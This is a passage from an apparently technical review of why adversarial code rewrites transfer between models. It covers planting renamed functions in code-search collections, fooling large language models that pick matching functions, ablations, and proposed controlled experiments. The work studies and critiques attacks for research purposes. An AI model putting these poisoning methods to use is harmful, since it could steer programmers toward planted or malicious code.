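| Nomic | 77.07 | 51.26 | 30.28 | 14.4 |
| Voyage | 77.54 | 43.91 | 25.66 | not tested |

On CosQA, every model's mean reciprocal rank fell below 10 when 10% of the functions were rewritten. But no single collection contained all the rewritten functions. Attacking all 500 queries at once at this rate would take about 25,000 rewritten functions, and the collection holds only 500.

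The shared corpus is more realistic because every query searches the same collection. It contained 500 functions, including the right answers to 20 queries. For each query, the group rewrote 50 irrelevant functions and kept the one that scored highest on CodeT5+. They then added these 20 functions, which made up about 4% of the corpus.

With 20 queries, each right answer that drops from first place to second lowers the average by 2.5 points. The losses on OASIS and Nomic are therefore equivalent to about five or six such drops, compared with about 15 on CodeT5+. The planted functions almost never pushed a right answer out of the top five. When five planted functions had to cover all 20 queries, four each, the losses were only 4 to 6 points on all three models.

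The difference between surrogate and targets is much clearer here, with one rewritten function per query, than in the first column of the table, where there are 50. With 50, some will probably rank above the right answer even if most transfer poorly.

Mean reciprocal rank also doesn't capture everything an attacker wants. If a planted function ranks second, below the correct answer, the score doesn't change, but a programmer may still copy the planted function. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), a study of text search, measures how often a planted passage appears among the top results. This measure would be a useful addition to the shared-corpus test.

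### Language models choosing a function

The group also used the RepoQA benchmark to test whether the rewritten functions fool large language models. In this benchmark, the model receives a detailed description and a set of candidate functions, and must pick the one that matches. For each description, the group replaced two irrelevant candidates with versions rewritten on CodeT5+, which took up less than 10% of the input.

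Average accuracy across Python, C++, Java, Rust and TypeScript fell from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, with drops of 14 to 22 points in individual languages. Both targets are newer than GPT-5-mini, and the surrogate is a 110-million-parameter model from 2023, so this is some of the strongest evidence so far that adversarial programs found using a small model can affect a large one.

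Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models picked the rewritten functions or made other mistakes. The number of queries is unclear because the paper's dataset summary lists 200 queries in three languages, while the results cover five languages. The experiment also had no matched random control.

### Gradients or query words

The best evidence on why these programs transfer comes from an ablation that removes one part of the attack at a time. The search always ran on CodeT5+. The first two result columns give the average rise in similarity on 10,000 CosQA pairs, and the last two give the fall in RepoQA accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

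| Version of the attack | CodeT5+ | Nomic | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.86 | 39.25 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| Without gradients | 30.91 | 35.35 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Without the query-word reward | 30.93 | 22.68 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Without the naming-style rule | 39.48 | 39.95 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Removing either the gradients or the query-word reward lowers the attack's gain on CodeT5+ by about 8 points. On Nomic, removing the gradients lowers the gain by only 3.9 points, while removing the reward lowers it by 16.6. The version without gradients often just uses words from the query as names, yet it keeps 90% of the full attack's gain on Nomic, so most of that gain doesn't depend on optimising against CodeT5+ through its gradients.

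The results for different values of α show the same pattern. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1, which gives query words more weight, added 5.9 points on the surrogate, CodeT5+, and 13.6 on the target, Nomic.

The gain can't be divided neatly between the two parts because they overlap. Gradients without the reward still raise similarity on Nomic by 22.68, and the gains from the two reduced versions add up to far more than the gain from the full attack. Much of the overlap probably arises because the gradients already favour query words. They measure what would bring the code closer to the query, and words related to the query are an obvious way to do that. In 83% of cases, the full method chose one of the 20 tokens with the highest influence, out of roughly 15,000 considered.

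The version without gradients still depends partly on the surrogate, CodeT5+. It uses CodeT5+'s token vectors to judge closeness and its similarity scores to choose the best round.

Gradients matter more for the language models, where removing them cuts the damage by more than a third. They may help the search choose which query words to use and where to put them. In the query "fastest way to load data", for example, `load` is more informative than `way`, probably for any model. Part of what the gradients contribute could therefore transfer even if the models share no peculiar weakness.

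The naming-style rule makes almost no difference to similarity, but without it the attack barely works on the language models. This result partly makes up for the missing random control, because the version without the rule still renames the two candidates, often to less coherent names, and accuracy falls by only about 4 points. Strange names alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 17-point fall.

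The large-scale ablation covers only CosQA, whose queries are short. CLARC's queries are long descriptions with many more words to choose from, so gradients may be more useful there. In the buffer-reversing example, the rise on Nomic was 0.40 with the full attack, 0.24 without gradients and 0.18 without the query-word reward. In a CosQA example, removing the gradients slightly increased the rise on OASIS.

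### What random names would do

The appendices to *Vulnerable Code Search* don't include a random-renaming control for similarity either. This omission is less serious than it would be for a classifier, because random renaming can easily change a label but is unlikely to make a function more similar to one particular query. Still, the original names may have made the function less similar to the query, in which case removing them would account for some of the rise in similarity.

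The closest available comparison is in CLARC, where Wang and colleagues replaced all identifiers with random names. For the 526 functions that depend only on standard libraries, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 86.23 to 72.78 for Nomic and from 86.93 to 80.68 for Voyage. CodeT5+ fell much further, from 58.84 to 29.52. This test can't serve as a baseline because it also renames identifiers in the correct answers, which the attack leaves unchanged. But it shows that Nomic and Voyage can usually find such functions without helpful names. The attack still affects both models because misleading names can raise a function's score even when the rest of its code doesn't support the match.

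A better control would choose names for each irrelevant function at random from the query's words, without using a model. If these names raised similarity on Nomic by nearly 35 points, the surrogate would have contributed very little. It would also be useful to score the rewritten functions with BM25, a keyword-ranking formula with no learned weights. Any rise in those scores could not come from a weakness shared by neural networks.

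*Vulnerable Code Search* argues that the attack targets a query's meaning rather than its exact words. It tests this by having GPT-5.4-mini write three paraphrases of each query and measuring their similarity to the functions rewritten for the original query. On CosQA, the rise in similarity on Nomic fell only from 39.25 with the original queries to 34.96 with the paraphrases. But just 41% of the tokens in the paraphrases were new, and models tend to give synonyms similar vectors.

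On CLARC, part of the gain was specific to the surrogate, CodeT5+, and disappeared with the paraphrases. The rise on CodeT5+ fell from 26.60 to 10.58, while the rise on OASIS hardly changed, at 13.00. With the paraphrases, the rises on all four models were between 36% and 42% of each model's normal gap. CodeT5+ had been at 98% with the original wording, so it lost its advantage over the targets.

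### Attacks without the query-word reward

The group adapted two older attacks to code search and tested them on 1,000 CosQA pairs. Neither has a separate reward for query words. DAMP, run on OASIS, raised similarity by 10.5 points on OASIS and by 10.8 to 16.2 points on the other three models. CodeAttack, which made about 10.8 million calls to Voyage, raised similarity by only 5.2 points on Voyage and by 5.6 to 8.8 points on the others.

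Both attacks produced larger rises on models they hadn't searched against, although the wider scales of Nomic and CodeT5+ account for some of this in DAMP's case. Yefet and colleagues had found no clear transfer for DAMP between two graph networks. The difference may come from the attack's goal. All search models learn to place a query near code that fits it, so a gradient towards the query is likely to favour related words on any of them. A gradient towards a wrong label in a classifier lacks this shared reference point.

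Evidence from text search is less encouraging for attackers. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) tested an attack that uses the same kind of first-order estimate to build 50-token nonsense passages, again with no separate reward for query words. They counted an attack as successful if a planted passage reached the top 20 results for a query. When passages built using one model were tested on another, most success rates were 0.0%. They suspect that the attack depends too heavily on the source model's gradients, and that differences between the models' token vectors prevent transfer.

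This fits the ablation, but the test was also much harder, because each passage had to match a whole cluster of queries and compete with about 2.7 million others. A passage could gain as much similarity on a second model as the rewritten functions gained on Nomic without the reward, and still miss the top 20.

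## Finding out what a transfer rate depends on

Transfer rates on code and text vary too much to safely assume that adversarial examples are "usually model-agnostic", as *Vulnerable Code Search* does to justify using a surrogate. A rate may depend partly on what the surrogate and target have in common: starting weights, pretraining data, pretraining objective, architecture, tokenizer or fine-tuning data. It may also depend on the kind of rewrite and on how easily the target changes its answer. In most experiments on code, several of these factors vary at once, so the best evidence on individual causes comes from images and ordinary text.

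### The size and direction of gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer with three measurable quantities. Two of them come from a short derivation. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most ε and wants to raise the target's loss. Using the surrogate, the best small move is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, g_s. If the target's gradient at the same input is g_t, the target's loss rises by roughly

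ε × |g_t| × cos(g_s, g_t)

Here |g_t| is the length of the target's gradient, and the cosine is 1 if the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the target's and 0 if the two are at right angles. For example, if g_t is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the surrogate's gradient points along the first axis, the cosine is 0.6 and the loss rises by 3ε. An attacker with direct access to the target could raise it by 5ε.

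The length of g_t reflects the target's own fragility, regardless of the surrogate. A fragile target raises the transfer rate from every surrogate, which can look like a shared weakness. Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. For each learning algorithm, they compared a strongly regularized version (one trained with a heavy penalty on complexity) with a weakly regularized one. The strongly regularized versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. But this relationship only holds within one algorithm. Weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable, so gradient size probably can't show whether CodeBERT or CodeT5 is more vulnerable either.

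Gradient alignment does allow comparisons between surrogates for the same target. When a surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, the search produced more similar changes on the two models, and the transferred attack came closer to matching a direct attack on the target.

The last quantity, loss variability, concerns only the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure how much the the surrogate's loss on a given input varies when it is retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. A high variance suggests that the weak point found by the search may be specific to one training run, so the target may not share it. Strongly regularized surrogates had less variable losses, and attacks built on them transferred better on average.

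### What carries over to program text

The derivation assumes small steps in any direction, which programs don't allow. But Demontis and colleagues also tested their account on Android malware, where the inputs are discrete, and their main findings held. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attack could add up to 30 features but remove none, so that the malware would still work.

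With this kind of limit, the attack changes only the few features with the largest gradients in the surrogate. Transfer therefore depends less on how closely the two models' full gradients align than on whether those features also affect the target's output much. Attacks that rename variables are similar because they change only a few names.

A given feature represented the same thing in all the malware classifiers, but models of code have no such shared features. CodeBERT and CodeT5 split a program into different tokens and learn their own vectors for them, so their gradients can't be compared in a common space. As in code search, renaming also changes the input too much for a gradient to predict the effect reliably.

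A practical substitute is to test the same few hundred renamings and insertions on both models, one at a time, and record how much each edit raises the loss. The correlation between the two models' loss increases stands in for gradient alignment, and the average increase on the target stands in for gradient size. To estimate loss variability, the experimenter can fine-tune the surrogate several times and measure how much each edit's effect changes. This method misses interactions, since two edits together may raise the loss by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

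### Mildly robust surrogates

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial versions of its training examples. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that image models trained this way with small perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary models, while large perturbations make them worse.

They attribute this to two competing effects of adversarial training. Near a minimum of the loss, a perturbation of length ε can add at most about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature there. Adversarial training penalises this extra loss, which makes the model smoother. A search on a smoother surrogate is less likely to find a weakness that only the surrogate has. But the perturbed images differ from ordinary ones, and training on them makes the model's gradients less aligned with those of an ordinary target. With small perturbations, smoothness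 increases quickly while alignment falls slowly. With large ones, the model is already smooth, and further training mainly reduces alignment.

Other training methods shift this balance too. The table gives the range of success rates, averaged over three random seeds, on four target networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

| Surrogate's training | Success on the targets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71–93% |
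| Adversarial | 83–92% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (keeps the loss low when the weights shift slightly) | 94–99.6% |
| Label smoothing, weaker setting (softens the training labels) | 45–62% |
| CutMix, stronger setting (pastes part of one image into another) | 16–23% |

Label smoothing made the models smoother but made transfer much worse, so smoothness alone isn't enough for good transfer. This partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues, who recommend strongly regularized surrogates because they are smoother and more stable.

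The target's training matters as well. Awad and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained image models, using surrogates of both kinds. When they replaced ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, accuracy fell from 32.88% to 26.58% for ordinary targets and from 48.09% to 13.16% for adversarially trained targets. Each comparison uses the same targets, so the errors they make without an attack can't explain the drop. The much larger drop for adversarially trained targets fits the alignment account, because the surrogate and target had both learned from perturbed images.

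No published experiment appears to have repeated either result with adversarial programs. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang et al., 2026) uses sharpness-aware minimization on a surrogate code model, but its attack poisons the target's training data. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of CodeBERT on programs with one, three or ten adversarially renamed variables, then use each copy as a surrogate to attack CodeT5.

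### Starting weights, corpus and objective

Shared starting weights are a reason to expect transfer between fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning changes an encoder only slightly, two classifiers built on it will have similar vectors for each token, and an odd name may affect their outputs in similar ways.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, provide some indirect evidence. They attacked 63 English text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. On news articles, attacks transferred 67.9% of the time between models that started from ELMo, a set of pretrained language representations. The rate was 45.7% between models whose word vectors started at random. But the ELMo models read characters as well as words, which could account for some of the gap. Among models that read only words, the rate was 47% to 50% between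 those with the same kind of pretrained vectors, barely higher than between those with random ones. These models took only their word vectors from pretraining, so the result may understate the effect of sharing a whole encoder.

A shared corpus could cause transfer even between models with separate weights, because both would learn the same associations between names and behaviour. This is hard to test with the well-known models of code, since CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 were all pretrained on CodeSearchNet. Yefet and colleagues found no clear transfer from GNN-FiLM to GGNN despite shared training data, but neither model was pretrained.

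The pretraining objective may affect how much a model relies on identifier names. CodeT5's training on masked identifiers should make it rely on them heavily, while GraphCodeBERT's data-flow training may make it rely on them less. Adversarial renamings might therefore transfer better between two models that rely heavily on names. Testing this would require pretraining otherwise identical models with different objectives. Comparing the released models doesn't isolate the objective, because they also differ in weights and often in tokenizer and architecture.

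### Architecture and tokenizer

Two models with the same architecture process a program in the same way, so they may develop similar weaknesses. If two models share a tokenizer, renaming an identifier at least changes their input tokens in the same way. Yuan and colleagues separated the effects of these factors in text models by changing one at a time.

They first trained two copies of each target with the same settings but different random starting weights, and measured transfer between the copies. This gave the base rate of transfer to expect when only the starting weights differ. They then compared the base rate with the transfer rate from surrogates that differed in one factor.

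Their example shows why the base rate is needed. Suppose a surrogate fools model A with 70% of its adversarial examples and model B with 50%, and the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. The transfer rate is higher on A, but much of that success comes from A being easy to fool. Compared with the base rates, the surrogate falls 20 points short on A and only 10 on B.

The table shows how far transfer fell below the base rate for PWWS, an attack that replaces words one after another.

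| Factor changed | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 points | 28.5 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 points | 11.4 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 4.5 points |

Tokenization mattered most here, probably because the options were words, pieces of words and single characters. Replacing a word changes one unit for a word-based model but many for a character-based one. CodeBERT and CodeT5 both split names into pieces, so their tokenizers differ less. Rewrites do transfer between code-search models with different tokenizers. The attack also matters. When a genetic algorithm replaced PWWS, the order of the four factors stayed the same, but every gap was under 5 points.

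Transfer was also asymmetric. Adversarial texts found on LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while those found on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. A single similarity score for a pair of models can't explain this difference, because the score is the same in both directions. Much of the difference is probably due to BERT-family models being harder to fool than LSTMs.

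For code, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* found that renamings chosen to attack one of its LSTM, Transformer and graph models also lowered the scores of the others, despite their different architectures. But the experiment had no pair of models that differed only in their random initialization, so it can't show how much more the attacks would have transferred between models with the same architecture.

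### Fine-tuning data and the kind of rewrite

Fine-tuning data can contain shortcuts, such as a variable name that appears mostly in defective functions. Two models fine-tuned on this data may both learn the shortcut, and renaming a variable could then fool both. The models may not need to see the same examples. In the digit experiment by Demontis and colleagues, the surrogate and target trained on separate images, and attacks from surrogates trained on 20% as much data transferred about as well. The SCAD attack's success rate also did not rise steadily as the surrogate and target shared more training data.

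A change in the kind of data may matter more. The surrogates trained with CutMix are an extreme case, but CutMix also mostly made the CIFAR-10 models less smooth, so the change in data may not explain the whole drop. Code models fine-tuned on different datasets present another difficulty. The datasets may define a defect differently, so an answer that is wrong by one dataset's definition could be right by the other's.

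The kind of rewrite could matter because renaming removes information, while dead code adds a distraction and lengthens the program. Li and Tang counted how often each of HABITAT's six kinds of insertion appeared in its successful attacks. For UniXcoder, 52.7% were `while False` loops. For CodeT5, 38.3% were uncalled functions and 34.6% were `if False` blocks. For CodeBERT, the successes were spread fairly evenly across the six kinds.

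Li and Tang conclude that the kind of insertion is a dominant factor in transfer, because blocks under `if False` and `while False` worked on all three models. But they measured each insertion's share of successful attacks, and HABITAT doesn't try every insertion equally often. Its bandit algorithm favors insertions that earned high rewards, so an insertion could have a large share only because the search used it often. The insertions also differ in length. A fair comparison would put each kind of insertion, padded to the same length, at the same places in the same programs and count how often it succeeded against each model.

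### HABITAT's position and attention measurements

Li and Tang also checked whether different models are sensitive to edits in the same places. For 100 programs from the authorship dataset, they took the embedding movements that HABITAT uses to rank insertion points and correlated them between models. The correlation was below 0.1 for most pairs of models.

This comparison is sound because it measures each movement within one model's own embedding space, and correlation ignores differences in scale. The result suggests that a list of sensitive positions found on CodeBERT would help little in attacking UniXcoder. It is also consistent with the weak gains HABITAT got from borrowed experience.

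However, the figure lacks a baseline. If the sensitive positions differ between two fine-tuning runs of the same model, we can't expect them to match closely between two different models. The measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are each model's correlation with a rerun of itself. If both were only 0.2, a measured 0.1 would imply a true correlation of 0.5. A low correlation also doesn't rule out transfer, because a finished program may contain several insertions, and each model may be fooled by a different one.

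Their attention measurements are harder to connect with transfer. Li and Tang calculated the share of attention that goes to tokens at most five places away. It averaged 0.484 for CodeLlama, 0.325 for CodeBERT and 0.027 for CodeT5. They say these differences directly explain why the models have different vulnerabilities. But the three models differ in many other ways, and nobody changed the attention pattern to see whether transfer also changed.

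The share also depends on program length and on which tokens a model can attend to. If an encoder spread its attention evenly over 400 tokens, the share would be about 0.027, the same as CodeT5's. For a decoder it would be about 0.077, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The measurements don't show whether the way models distribute attention affects which adversarial programs fool them.

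### Comparing embeddings

Li and Tang also compared different models' embeddings of the same programs. They report average distances of 3.559 between CodeT5 and CodeLlama, 21.945 between CodeBERT and CodeT5, and 21.846 between CodeBERT and CodeLlama. They conclude from these distances that CodeT5 and CodeLlama have similar feature spaces, which would partly explain transfer between them.

The distances can't support this, because each model's coordinates are arbitrary. In the two-dimensional example below, model B is model A with every vector rotated by 90 degrees.

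| Program | Model A | Model B | Cosine between A and B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| q | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| r | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The distances between p, q and r are the same in B as in A, even though the cosines make the models look unrelated. Any classifier on A's vectors has an equivalent on B's, with its weights rotated in the same way as the vectors. The two classifiers would make identical predictions and fail on the same adversarial programs. A rotation of 180 degrees would make every cosine −1 and leave the predictions unchanged.

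HABITAT's figures may reflect little more than the lengths of the vectors. Three vectors at right angles to one another, with lengths of about 21.8 for CodeBERT, 2.9 for CodeT5 and 2.0 for CodeLlama, would produce all three reported distances. Such lengths exist for many sets of three distances, so this isn't proof. But the reported cosines are close to zero, as they would be for vectors at right angles. The cosine between CodeBERT and CodeT5 is 0.051 on average, and those for the other pairs are at most 0.002. The two measures also disagree about CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are the most similar pair by cosine but the least similar by distance.

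Another problem is that the models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Li and Tang's distance formula leaves out the longer vector's extra coordinates, so a comparison of CodeBERT with CodeLlama-7B uses only the first 768 of CodeLlama's 4,096.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids these problems by comparing relationships between programs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) chose it for comparing image networks over two older methods based on canonical correlation, which looks for directions in the two sets of vectors that vary together. In its simplest form, CKA works as follows:

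1. Run both models on the same programs.
2. For each model, subtract the average vector from every program's vector.
3. Take the inner product of every pair of programs within each model. This gives a table K for the first model and a table L for the second.
4. Multiply matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by √(sum of K² × sum of L²).

The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the vectors already average to zero, and both models give the same table:

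| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| q | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| r | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The sum of matching products and the divisor are both 10, so CKA is 1. The two models' vectors can differ in length because the tables have one row per program, not one per coordinate.

With few programs and very long vectors, CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated models, because almost all of a program's similarity is with itself. An experimenter should also shuffle the order of the programs for one model and recalculate CKA as a baseline.

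A high CKA score doesn't guarantee transfer either. Two models may represent ordinary programs similarly but respond differently to dead code. CKA would be more relevant if calculated on the changes that a fixed set of rewrites causes in each model's vectors. In image research, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that more complex networks such as DenseNet had lower CKA scores but were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. If similarity were the main cause of transfer, these networks would more likely be less vulnerable.

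### Why CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT can't separate the causes

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT may be a poor pair for testing the effect of architecture. Yang and colleagues describe GraphCodeBERT as having the same architecture as CodeBERT, with data flow added, and most other factors are the same too. Jha and Reddy, however, include the two models as representatives of different categories, with GraphCodeBERT as the graph model. The table compares this pair with the pair CodeBERT and CodeT5.

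| Factor | CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT | CodeBERT and CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | GraphCodeBERT started from CodeBERT's | separate |
| Pretraining corpus | CodeSearchNet | CodeSearchNet, plus C and C# for CodeT5 |
| Tokenizer | same | different |
| Architecture | same encoder, with data flow as extra input for GraphCodeBERT | encoder; encoder-decoder |
| Objective | GraphCodeBERT adds two data-flow tasks | mostly different |

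A high transfer rate from CodeBERT to GraphCodeBERT could be due to the weights GraphCodeBERT inherited, or to the models' shared corpus, tokenizer or encoder design. A low rate could be due to GraphCodeBERT's data-flow input, new training objectives or additional training. Adding CodeT5 to the comparison wouldn't identify the cause, because it differs from both models in almost all of these respects.

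Two extra models would help. One is GraphCodeBERT fine-tuned without its data-flow input, which would show the effect of that input when starting from the same pretrained weights. The other is CodeBERT pretrained further on masked tokens alone, for as many steps as GraphCodeBERT received. Comparing it with GraphCodeBERT would separate the effect of longer training from that of adding data flow.

### Changing one factor at a time

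A fuller experiment would follow the design of Yuan and colleagues but pretrain small models of code from scratch, since the released models don't provide the right pairs.

1. Choose a reference model, such as a six-layer encoder pretrained on masked tokens from half the repositories in CodeSearchNet.
2. Fine-tune it on one labelled dataset with five random seeds. Use some of the resulting models as surrogates and the others as targets for the baseline.
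3. Pretrain the reference again from different random weights, keeping everything else the same.
4. Pretrain further versions, each with one more change: the other half of the repositories, a different objective, a different architecture or a different tokenizer.
5. Fine-tune all of them on the same data, again with several seeds. Separately, fine-tune the original reference on different examples from the same source.
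6. Freeze the adversarial programs found on the surrogates, with a matched random rewrite of each, and run them on every target. Use only programs that all the models first answered correctly.
7. Repeat the experiment separately for renaming and for dead code.

The third step is essential because changing the corpus, objective, architecture or tokenizer also means starting again with new weights. The right baseline for a model with a new tokenizer, for example, is the model from the third step. Comparing it with a second fine-tuning run of the reference would mix the effects of the tokenizer and the new weights.

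All the numbers in this sample results table are invented. The excess is the conditional transfer rate minus the random control.

| How the target differs from the surrogate | Conditional rate | Random control | Excess | Change from the right baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed only | 62% | 14% | 48 | baseline |
| Fine-tuning examples | 55% | 15% | 40 | −8 |
| New pretrained weights | 41% | 14% | 27 | −21 |
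| New weights and corpus | 37% | 13% | 24 | −3 |
| New weights and objective | 34% | 12% | 22 | −5 |
| New weights and architecture | 35% | 17% | 18 | −9 |
| New weights and tokenizer | 28% | 16% | 12 | −15 |

The second and third rows use the first row as their baseline, and the last four use the third. In this example, starting weights matter most, followed by the tokenizer. Changing the architecture reduces transfer more than changing the objective does, after subtracting the random control. The conditional rates alone, 35% for the architecture and 34% for the objective, give the opposite order because the model with the new architecture is also more fragile.

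Each of the last five rows needs several pretraining runs, because a difference seen in one run could come from its random initialization rather than, say, a new tokenizer. If the excess has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and each row has three runs, the 95% interval for the difference between two rows would be about 9 points either way. The tokenizer's effect would then be clear, the architecture's would be borderline, and the other two could easily be due to chance.

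Repeating the experiment with the changed models as surrogates would show whether transfer is asymmetric. The design could still miss effects that appear only in combination. For instance, a new tokenizer might matter only for renaming, or only when the corpus also changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite a large study of image attacks in realistic settings, which found that the surrogate's properties interact in such complicated ways that it could only recommend choosing a surrogate by trial and error.

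A useful comparison could follow Feng and colleagues, who trained CodeBERT both with and without RoBERTa's starting weights. Fine-tuning both versions on the same data and testing each against a classifier built on RoBERTa would show how much inherited weights add to transfer, although those weights also carry what RoBERTa learned from English text.

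## Judging whether shared non-robust features explain transfer

One explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data learn to rely on the same cues, so a rewrite that reverses a cue for one model also reverses it for others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for image classifiers and calls such cues non-robust features. Its definitions also work for programs, although there is much less evidence for the explanation there.

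### What makes a feature non-robust

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 or −1. For images, the attacker may make small changes to the pixels. For programs, let R(x) be the set of versions of x that the allowed rewrites can produce, including x itself. Then:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

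robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x′) over all x′ in R(x)

A feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the correct label, and robust if that correlation stays positive under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make to the input. A useful non-robust feature helps the model on ordinary data, but an attacker can alter it to make the model predict wrongly.

The rewrites in R(x) must also leave the correct answer unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) requires modifications to preserve the task's label, which is different from preserving the program's behaviour. In tasks such as authorship attribution, a modification can meet one condition without meeting the other.

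In an invented dataset, half the functions have a defect (+1) and half don't (−1). A naming cue is +1 if the function has a local variable called `buf` and −1 otherwise. It agrees with the label 70% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A structural cue is +1 if the function contains a `for` loop and −1 otherwise. It agrees with the label 65% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.3. Each cue is equally accurate on functions with and without defects.

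| Allowed rewrites | Naming cue, robust usefulness | Structural cue, robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap independent statements | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rename local variables | −1 | 0.3 |
| Insert dead code | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Rename, insert dead code and turn `for` into `while` | −1 | −1 |

Renaming can always add or remove the name `buf`, so it can make the naming cue wrong for every function, but it never affects the loop. An attacker who can only insert dead code can add an unused `buf` or a `for` loop that never runs, but can't remove either. On functions without a defect, these insertions can make both cues wrong every time, bringing both averages to −1. On functions with a defect, they don't help the attacker, and the averages stay at 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows the averages over both halves of the data.

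Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which transformations an attacker can apply and how many. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines its attacker by how many transformations it can apply in sequence. For example, a feature that takes two transformations to reverse is robust against an attacker limited to one.

Ordinary training favors features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust. If a naming cue is right 70% of the time, a loop cue is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, the most accurate rule follows the naming cue whenever the two disagree. Two networks with quite different architectures could both learn this rule, and then every renaming that fooled one would fool the other.

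### The argument applied to code

The explanation depends on a chain of claims:

1. The training data contain useful cues that an allowed rewrite can reverse.
2. The surrogate and the target both learn these cues.
3. The search fools the surrogate by reversing them.
4. The same rewrite therefore reverses them for the target and changes its answer.

The last step works only if the target gives the cue enough weight. A target that also relies on other evidence may keep its original answer, so shared cues would often produce only partial transfer.

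Yefet and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim with a baseline they ran against code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. The baseline uses only the training data to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong name. It calculates what share of each variable name's occurrences fall in methods with the chosen name, and uses the variable names with the highest shares. Another baseline renames a variable to the chosen method name, or to names with similar vectors. Both baselines had as many attempts as DAMP, the gradient attack. The table gives success rates for renaming one variable, calculated from the published robustness figures.

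| Wrong name sought | Copying that name | Names chosen from training data | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 27.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| `run` | 4.9% | 59.1% | 48.5% |
| `value` | 0.2% | 28.2% | 23.3% |
| `size` | 0.5% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| `load` | 13.3% | 14.5% | 44.4% |
| `isEmpty` | 11.4% | 1.9% | 21.0% |
| Average of all ten tested | 10.6% | 28.2% | 38.5% |

Names chosen without access to any model beat DAMP for four of the ten targets. For at least those targets, code2vec had learned associations between variable names and method names that anyone could find in the training data. The success with `mergeFrom` may come from automatically generated code, which tends to repeat the same variable names.

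The baseline did much worse on `isEmpty`. This may be because a variable name that occurs only once in the training data, in an `isEmpty` method, gets a perfect score, even though code2vec has had little chance to learn anything about it.

This experiment involved one model, so it can't show that other models learn the same associations. Testing the same names on a second model trained on the same Java methods would check this without a surrogate, but nobody appears to have tried it.

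Evidence for the second claim is weaker. *Vulnerable Code Search* suggests overlapping pretraining data as a possible cause of transfer between search models, but too few of those models have public training details to check this. Li and Tang found that models' sensitivities to insertions at the same positions were mostly uncorrelated. This is slight evidence against shared cues, at least for dead code.

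### Other explanations for the same result

Two fragile models can fail on the same program without relying on the same cue. When Yefet and colleagues tried to make code2vec give any wrong answer, randomly chosen variable names succeeded on 65.9% of methods, names chosen from the training data on only 46.5%, and DAMP on 94%. Names with no particular association with a wrong answer were therefore enough to disrupt most of these methods.

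DAMP also worked without rare names. When Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with only 10,000 variable names in its vocabulary, the attack succeeded 93.4% of the time. However, a common name can still be out of place in a particular method.

A matched random control removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all. The search may pick names that disrupt almost any model more than random names do, and the excess over the control would then partly reflect general fragility. The models' wrong answers help distinguish shared features from general fragility, because a name associated with `run` should push several models towards `run`, while general disruption should scatter their answers.

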